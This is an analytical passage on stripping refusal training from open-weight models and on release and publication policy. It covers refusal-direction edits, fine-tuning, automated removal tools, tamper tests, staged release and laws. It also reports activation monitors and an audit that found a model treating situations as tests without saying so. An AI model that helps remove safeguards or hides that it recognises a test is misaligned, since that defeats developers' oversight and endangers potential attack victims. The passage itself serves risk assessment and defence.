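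The developer of one removal tool, who regards safety training as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine". 何 (2026), summarising the same reporting in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, adds the developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. The claim may be true, but the developer has an interest in making it, and a platform's tags and download counts can't confirm it. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

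Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 work on the refusal direction, wants research on ways to let users customise a model without removing nearly all its limits. Further training can do part of this. Neuwinger and colleagues used it to make Apertus refuse far fewer harmless requests. Letting each user switch off one kind of refusal may be harder, because the directions that Joad and colleagues found for different kinds were only partly separate. Still, most complaints about needless refusals are about which requests a developer chose to refuse, and better choices would satisfy many of the people who now download models with no limits.

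### Testing a model as if it had no refusals

A developer about to publish weights could measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. This refusal rate is useful for assessing ordinary use, because most users will run the model unmodified, and refusals will stop some casual misuse and some accidents in products built on it. The rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Tampering undid the safeguards of every model in TamperBench, and in one chat model, returning 1% of the weights to their base values was enough to undo them.

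To assess the risk from an attacker who removes a model's refusals, the developer has to find out what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve problems from hacking competitions in an environment where it could write and run code. Finally, they compared the altered models with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI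 model.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

OpenAI assumed that safeguards would fail and measured what the model could do without them, adding new training where an attacker might, whereas TamperBench tests whether safeguards survive. This difference matters for the release decision because OpenAI's test began with a model that already complied, so it did not depend on whether an attacker would use fine-tuning, pruning or a refusal direction.

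OpenAI's evaluation has limits. The company chose the fields, the tests and the threshold, and it had a commercial interest in the result. The developer tests once, but the published model stays in use, so an attacker with better data or with tools that appeared a year later might get more out of the same weights. A margin of safety for future improvements would help, but nobody has a well-founded estimate of how large it should be.

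#### Comparing a release with existing models

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models reflects marginal risk, which is how much harmful help a release adds to what people can already get. Suppose a model's harmful help is its willingness times its knowledge, as in the earlier example. Once its refusals are removed, a new model with a knowledge of 0.8 has a willingness of 1 and can provide 0.8. If an existing open model can provide 0.75, the new release adds 0.05.

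This is a sensible way to judge one release, and a developer who ignored it would withhold a model that changes almost nothing. But the comparison point moves each time somebody publishes a better model. Ten releases in a row could each pass the test by adding only 0.05, and together raise the available help from 0.3 to 0.8. An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's threshold for high risk, avoids this problem, but a developer who stops at the limit achieves little if a competitor goes past it a month later.

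Competitors seem to follow quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits the more recent range. It judged that model, released in June 2026, similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026.

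#### What developers report

Few developers have described any comparable test. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 language model family from each of ten organisations. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release, or methods for tracing modified copies.

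Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may do more than it reports. The survey also dates from October 2025. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these safeguards, but about a year later the company withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons.

### Withholding the base model

Many developers publish a base model alongside the chat model. This helps attackers because the base model has had little or no training to refuse, and because it provides the reference values for edits like the 1% edit by Arora and colleagues.

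Withholding the base model would block that edit but not the others, because suppressing a refusal direction and fine-tuning require only the chat model. OpenAI released gpt-oss only as a chat model, and still tested it on the assumption that somebody would remove the refusals.

Withholding a base model also hinders research. Comparing a base model with its chat version is one of the few ways to see what refusal training changed, and outside developers use base models to build chat models with their own rules. A company that trains on filtered data may have a further reason to publish its base model, so that others can check whether the dangerous knowledge is missing. On balance, withholding the base model looks like a weak safeguard with fairly serious drawbacks. It might make more sense for an unusually capable model if tests showed that the base version was much easier to misuse, but those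 tests would need to include modified versions of the chat model.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can let selected users try a model on its servers before publishing the weights, while it can still fix problems, add safeguards or decide not to publish. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights once they are downloaded.

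*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits modification and redistribution with almost no conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, limit access to their most capable cybersecurity models to organisations that register. The dates show that the delay gave outside assessors little time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
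| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay for its weights |
| Late August | The weights become public |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its study |
| Early October | Hugging Face removes an altered copy advertised for cyberattacks |
| 29 October | AsiaOne reports Irregular's results |

All three outside assessments appeared after the weights were public, the first about three weeks later, so their published findings could not affect the decision to release. Z.ai's partners may have told the company similar things in private, and some outsiders may have needed the weights to run their tests. A delay is more useful if it lasts long enough for testers to finish and if the developer states in advance which results would stop the release. Otherwise it mostly gives defenders a head start. That has some value, but two weeks is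 a short time to find flaws in widely used software, fix them and get users to install the fixes.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical options between a hosted service and a full download. In a split deployment, users run part of the network and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. Generating each word then requires communication between the user's machine and the servers, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if they are a small part of the model. Another option, locking a model to certified hardware, requires special equipment. A third is encryption that lets a model compute on data without decrypting it, but this so far works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

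Staging is worthwhile mainly because a developer can't get the copies back if it publishes a month too early, whereas waiting a month too long loses users a month of benefits. The consequences of an early release shrink as other developers catch up, which may not take long with a gap of only a few months. Delay therefore does less harm to the world than it first appears, but one cautious developer can postpone the risks only for a limited time.

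### How the law treats open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules for general-purpose AI. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must do adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

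The Act doesn't specify how far a developer must plan for other people removing refusals. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to take their release strategy into account. It lists initially withholding the weights as a possible measure. Judging by tampering tests, refusal training alone would be unlikely to meet the code's robustness standard in an open-weight model, so a developer would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and no Chinese developer was among its first signatories, which leaves out many of the companies that publish the most widely used weights.

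People who modify a model rarely take on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the change uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training all the parameters of a 320-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. This is less than a thousandth of the threshold, and removing refusals generally takes far less. The threshold makes sense for a small company adapting a model to its own documents, but computation is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's safety.

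California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Large developers of such models must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law makes no general exception for open weights, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. However, the high threshold probably excludes most open-weight models released so far, and the law doesn't specifically require developers to test how a model behaves after someone removes its refusals. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 after strong opposition, including from supporters of open models.

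## Arguments about publishing attribution methods

Researchers who find a way to remove refusals must also decide whether to release it, mostly without laws to guide them. Their work is dual-use, because the same result can help people protect models or remove their safeguards. In a statement at the end of their 2024 paper, Wei and colleagues accepted that adversaries might use their work, but gave three reasons for publishing it. They saw no added risk, because anyone could already download the Llama 2 base model, which had no safeguards. They expected that knowing how brittle refusal was would encourage developers to build something stronger. They also argued that their work did not make removal much cheaper, because fine-tuning already undid refusals at low cost.

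### The existing base model

The first reason was roughly right for Llama 2, although it was too strong to say there was "no" added risk. Base models are poor assistants, and in experiments by Arora and colleagues, an edited chat model gave more useful answers to harmful requests than its base model did. Removing refusals from a chat model can therefore give an attacker more help than the base model would. This mattered little for Llama 2, because the model was weak by current standards and anyone could train its base version on ordinary instruction data that contained no refusals.

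The reason doesn't apply where the developer has withheld the base model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wei and colleagues also judged the risk only for the models they tested, but other people can apply a published method to every model released later. Wright (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*. The unaltered model scored about 90% on three tests of refusing dangerous requests. With its refusals removed, it scored 3%, 2% and 12% and lost no significant ability. Unlike Llama 2, GLM-5.3 can also build working exploits.

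A small calculation shows how the risk from one paper can change after publication. Suppose a share p₀ of the people who want a compliant model could obtain one without the paper, and a share p₁ can obtain one with it. If k is the amount of harmful help that the best open model can give, the paper adds, per person,

added help = (p₁ − p₀) × k

If the paper raises the share of these people who can remove refusal from 50% to 55%, and k is 0.1, it adds 0.005. When a better model raises k to 0.8, the same five points add 0.04, eight times as much, even if nobody has published anything new about refusal. But other removal methods may have spread in the meantime. If 90% could now remove refusal without the paper and 91% with it, the paper adds only 0.008 with k at 0.8. Researchers who published in 2024 had to guess how both k and their paper's effect on the share would change.

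### Stronger safeguards

The second reason has held up well in research but rather poorly in released models. Distributed safety alignment and similar methods use attribution scores to spread refusal across more of the network. Decoy directions are another defence against a published weakness. Voss (2026) reports in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* that decoy directions cut the success rate of an automated removal tool from 88.7% to 18%. Optimising them also took 30 to 450 times fewer resources than optimising training-based defences.

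But these defences came slowly. SafeNeuron appeared two years after the removal study, and none of the ten technical reports that Casper and colleagues surveyed mentioned tamper-resistant training. Meanwhile, people uploaded thousands of altered models to Hugging Face. The delay makes sense, because someone who removes refusals only has to make one edit work, while a developer has to check that a defence doesn't weaken the model too much or cause needless refusals. Knowing about a weakness also doesn't give a company much reason to pay for the repair, because the people harmed by a stripped model are often not its customers.

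Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a broader version of the same argument in an open letter in July 2026. According to Wright, Huang claimed that open-weight models are well suited to effective safeguards because a wide community can examine them. Meta, Hugging Face and Microsoft endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not, and all of these companies have money at stake. Huang is probably right that openness helps people find flaws, since outsiders with open weights produced most of the evidence on how refusal works, but a fix applies only to the next release.

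### The cost of removal

The third reason applied to the attribution method itself. In the same paper, a little fine-tuning on ordinary examples undid most of Llama 2's refusals without any scoring of weights, so a person who wanted a compliant model in 2024 did not need to know which 3% of weights the removal study had identified.

This defence is harder to extend to later work on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues describe their edit as simpler than fine-tuning because it requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. Others have since automated this kind of removal, so users no longer have to understand it. For small models, the main barrier was probably skill rather than computing power, and automation reduces the skill required. Vonk estimates that removing refusal is cheap even for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

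Comparing each new method with the easiest existing one has a weakness too, because it can miss the combined effect of several small improvements. If five successive papers each cut the effort of removal by 20%, each contribution could fairly be called modest, but together they would cut the effort by about two thirds. Nobody could have expected Wei and colleagues to answer for later work, but a conference or laboratory that reviews many such papers could consider the total reduction.

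### What attribution adds for an attacker

Attribution methods have probably contributed little to the spread of models without safety behaviours, since broad edits remove refusals almost as completely as edits guided by attribution. Arora and colleagues' edit to 1% of the weights also took more preparation than a broad edit, because it required both the base and the chat model and a round of reinforcement learning.

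The evidence so far suggests that defences do not make attribution more useful to an attacker. When Xie and colleagues attacked their defended Qwen 2.5 7B, the cruder method of suppressing one direction worked, but selecting neurons by their scores did not. The argument for expecting otherwise is that an attacker who fails with one method has good reason to try another, and every published method adds to the choice.

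### Methods, findings, code and models

People who argue about whether to publish this research may mean different things by "publish". A researcher can publish a general method, a finding, working code or a modified model, and these differ in how much they help attackers relative to defenders.

| What the researcher publishes | Help to an attacker | Help to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| A general attribution method | Little until somebody adapts it to refusal | Large, since audits and detectors can use it |
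| The finding that refusal is fragile | Shows that removal is worth trying | Shows developers and regulators not to rely on refusal |
| Working code for removal | Replaces skill with a download | Lets others check results and test defences |
| A modified model | Replaces the work altogether | Small, since a developer can make its own |

General methods are the easiest case. SNIP, the gradient score in the 2024 study, dates from 2019 and was developed to shrink networks, so withholding the study would not have kept the formula from the public. General methods are also used in work unrelated to removing refusals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and they released the code and a public demonstration. The tool uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which Eswar and colleagues used to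 score rows for refusal. A rule that restricted attribution methods because of their possible use against refusal would have to cover work like this too.

The finding that refusal is fragile fits in one sentence, so it is very hard to keep secret once a few people know it. It also provides much of the defensive value. A regulator can learn from it that a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that a model is safe if anyone can edit it, and a developer can decide to test the model without its refusals. They can do this without the code, but they need to trust the result, and that usually depends on somebody else having repeated the experiment.

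That makes code the most difficult of the four. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in two defences partly because they could run the developers' own software. Attack code can also help expose weaknesses in defences. The test of decoy directions was more convincing because it included an automated tool that other people also use. If every team wrote its own attack, a team could easily write a weak one and report that its defence was strong.

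Both Wei and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues released their code. A more cautious team could publish the code that computes scores and share the code that alters a model only with researchers who ask. A competent engineer could write the missing code, so this would deter only people with less skill. But a ready-made tool helps those people most, and restricting it would do fairly little harm to science.

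Of everything a paper can release, a model with its safety behaviours removed helps attackers the most and adds the least knowledge. Readers can check a claim about removal by running code on the original developer's weights, so a paper rarely needs to include a stripped model. Some researchers want compliant models for testing, but they could request them. The case for withholding stripped models also gets stronger as models improve. Releasing a stripped GLM-5.3 gives users a far more capable model than a stripped Llama 2, which could do little, and saves them the work and expense of altering it themselves.

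Asked about stripped models in November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The remark came in a discussion of whether Hugging Face should host such models, so he wasn't necessarily having second thoughts about the 2024 paper. That paper expressed the hope that its findings would contribute to the debate on responsible release. Arditi's interest in models that users can customise suggests that he sees a demand for fewer refusals and thinks current methods meet it badly. George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, called the stripped models "certainly problematic".

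### Sharing with a small group first

Interpretability researchers had debated publication before anyone removed refusals with their methods. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether the field should publish its work on the mechanisms inside networks. They feared that a better understanding of networks would help companies build more capable ones faster than it helped anyone make them safe. They judged that interpretability had led to very few capability gains, but warned that this might only mean the field was not yet good enough to be useful for anything.

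Hobbhahn and Chan proposed sorting findings by risk. Researchers would first show those that might speed up AI development to a small number of trusted people and organisations, and would publish the rest widely. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few publication decisions to have most of the effect, so a run of harmless minor papers would be poor evidence that a major one was safe.

The colleagues whose opinions they collected disagreed with one another. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders. Stephen Casper, who later led the review of open problems in managing open-weight models, thought that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. Neel Nanda also considered the choice of project more important than the choice to publish, and he opposed secrecy because he thought that getting good at interpretability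 was crucial. A year later he co-wrote the refusal-direction paper. This is consistent with his earlier position, because the 2023 debate was about findings that make models more capable, and the refusal work only lets people use abilities that the model already has.

Sharing a new removal method with a small group first helps if the group can act on it before it becomes public. A developer about to publish weights could try the method on its own model, change the training, or decide to keep the model on its servers. Even a short warning might be useful because new versions appear so quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August, so two months' notice of a weakness in GLM-5.2 could have affected GLM-5.3.

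Sharing a result with a closed group first may give only a short head start, because outsiders can rediscover the result when its ingredients are already public, as the scoring formulas were. Choosing the group is also difficult. The obvious members are large AI companies, but people outside those companies do much of the work on refusal. Wei and colleagues were at Princeton, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* lists Arditi as independent. A closed group could easily leave out the people most likely to find the next weakness, while giving companies that sell closed models early knowledge of flaws in open ones.

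### Disclosure in computer security

Computer security has an established way to handle dangerous findings. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. The maker writes a patch, the researcher publishes, and users install the patch. Attackers also learn about the flaw, but by then many of their targets have fixed it.

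Disclosing a flaw can still do some good when there is no patch. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note about a flaw that let a malicious model repository leave program files on a user's computer, even if the user declined to trust the repository. No patch was available at the time, but readers could protect themselves immediately by following CERT/CC's advice to avoid using the affected function with untrusted repositories and to check the folder where such files collect.

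Downloaded weights lack a patch, but they differ from vulnerable software more basically in whom the flaw puts at risk. A software user normally wants a flaw closed because the user is the one at risk. A user who strips a model wants its refusals gone, and would decline to install even a perfect repair from the developer. The people at risk are others, such as the owners of systems that the model might help to attack, and they have no copy to repair.

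A hosted model fits the older pattern much better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bounty programme, with hundreds of participants so far, that pays outsiders to report ways around the company's safeguards. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on the filters that screen for help with biological weapons, and compared the results with those of an automated system it had built to find the same kind of weakness. Anthropic can use the findings from either to strengthen the filters, and no customer can keep the old version.

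The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Wright reports that outside security researchers got two of these models to give instructions for making bioweapons and planning assassinations, and that the company began an internal investigation. Moonshot can act on the results in the service it runs and in future models, but it can't change copies on other people's machines.

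A warning about refusal can therefore still be worthwhile, but researchers have to go beyond the usual procedure of contacting only the model's maker, which misses most of the people who could act. Companies that host the model can add filters and probes. Developers training a similar model can test for the same weakness. If a model stripped of refusal is good at finding flaws in software, the makers of that software need time to fix them, and they gain far more from an early warning than the model's users do.

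### What defenders have gained

Much of the defensive benefit comes from general methods for reading a model's activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads activations might still catch a problem that never appears in the text. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such methods, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

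*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which turns activations into sentences. One model describes an activation in words, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Both models receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. A description can be wrong even when the rebuilt activation is accurate, so they checked these cases with other methods. They then published the training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models.

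*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the paper most closely related to the work on refusal, shows how similar the defensive and offensive uses of attribution are. Shone and Dunlap choose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning, and provided evidence that most of the unlearning methods tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer would very much want to know before release.

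But Shone and Dunlap also found that the same neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, so a neuron used to detect harmful text may also be usable to control the model. Authors could report how well such neurons detect harmful text without listing the ones that affect refusal, but anyone with the weights could repeat the search.

Published research has helped defenders of hosted models more than defenders of open ones. A company can run a monitor on its own servers, and the research makes that monitor better. Hosts of stripped models may benefit too, because removing refusals doesn't always remove the model's ability to recognise harm. In a transcript from Anthropic that Wright describes, the altered GLM-5.3 went through ethical objections to a violent request before complying. When someone runs a stripped model at home, nobody else can inspect its activations.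 For that case, the research has mainly produced defences that few developers seem to use and a more realistic idea of how much protection refusal training gives.

Monitors and audits rely on general attribution methods and rarely on code for removing refusals or on models that have had their refusals removed. A research group could therefore keep that code and those models private with almost no loss to monitoring or auditing. Developers of tamper-resistant models would lose more, because they need strong attacks to test against, but there are few enough of them that they could request the code individually.

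### Conference rules

Conferences ask authors to think about misuse but leave most of the decision to them. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which published the work of Wei and colleagues, required a statement on broader impact in 2024. Authors who saw nothing to discuss could use a stock sentence, so Wei and colleagues largely chose to include their detailed argument about dual use. NeurIPS, another large conference, has a checklist with a question about whether authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. That question clearly covers a stripped model, but it may not cover code that lets any reader produce one in an afternoon, although such code could lead to many more stripped models.

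Security conferences have firmer expectations about disclosure. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors that giving a maker 45 to 90 days' warning before publication is generally enough. A fixed period makes less sense for methods that remove refusal from open-weight models, because existing copies will still be vulnerable when it ends. Reviewers could instead ask what a paper's code adds to existing tools, both on the older models in its experiments and on the strongest open model available at the time.
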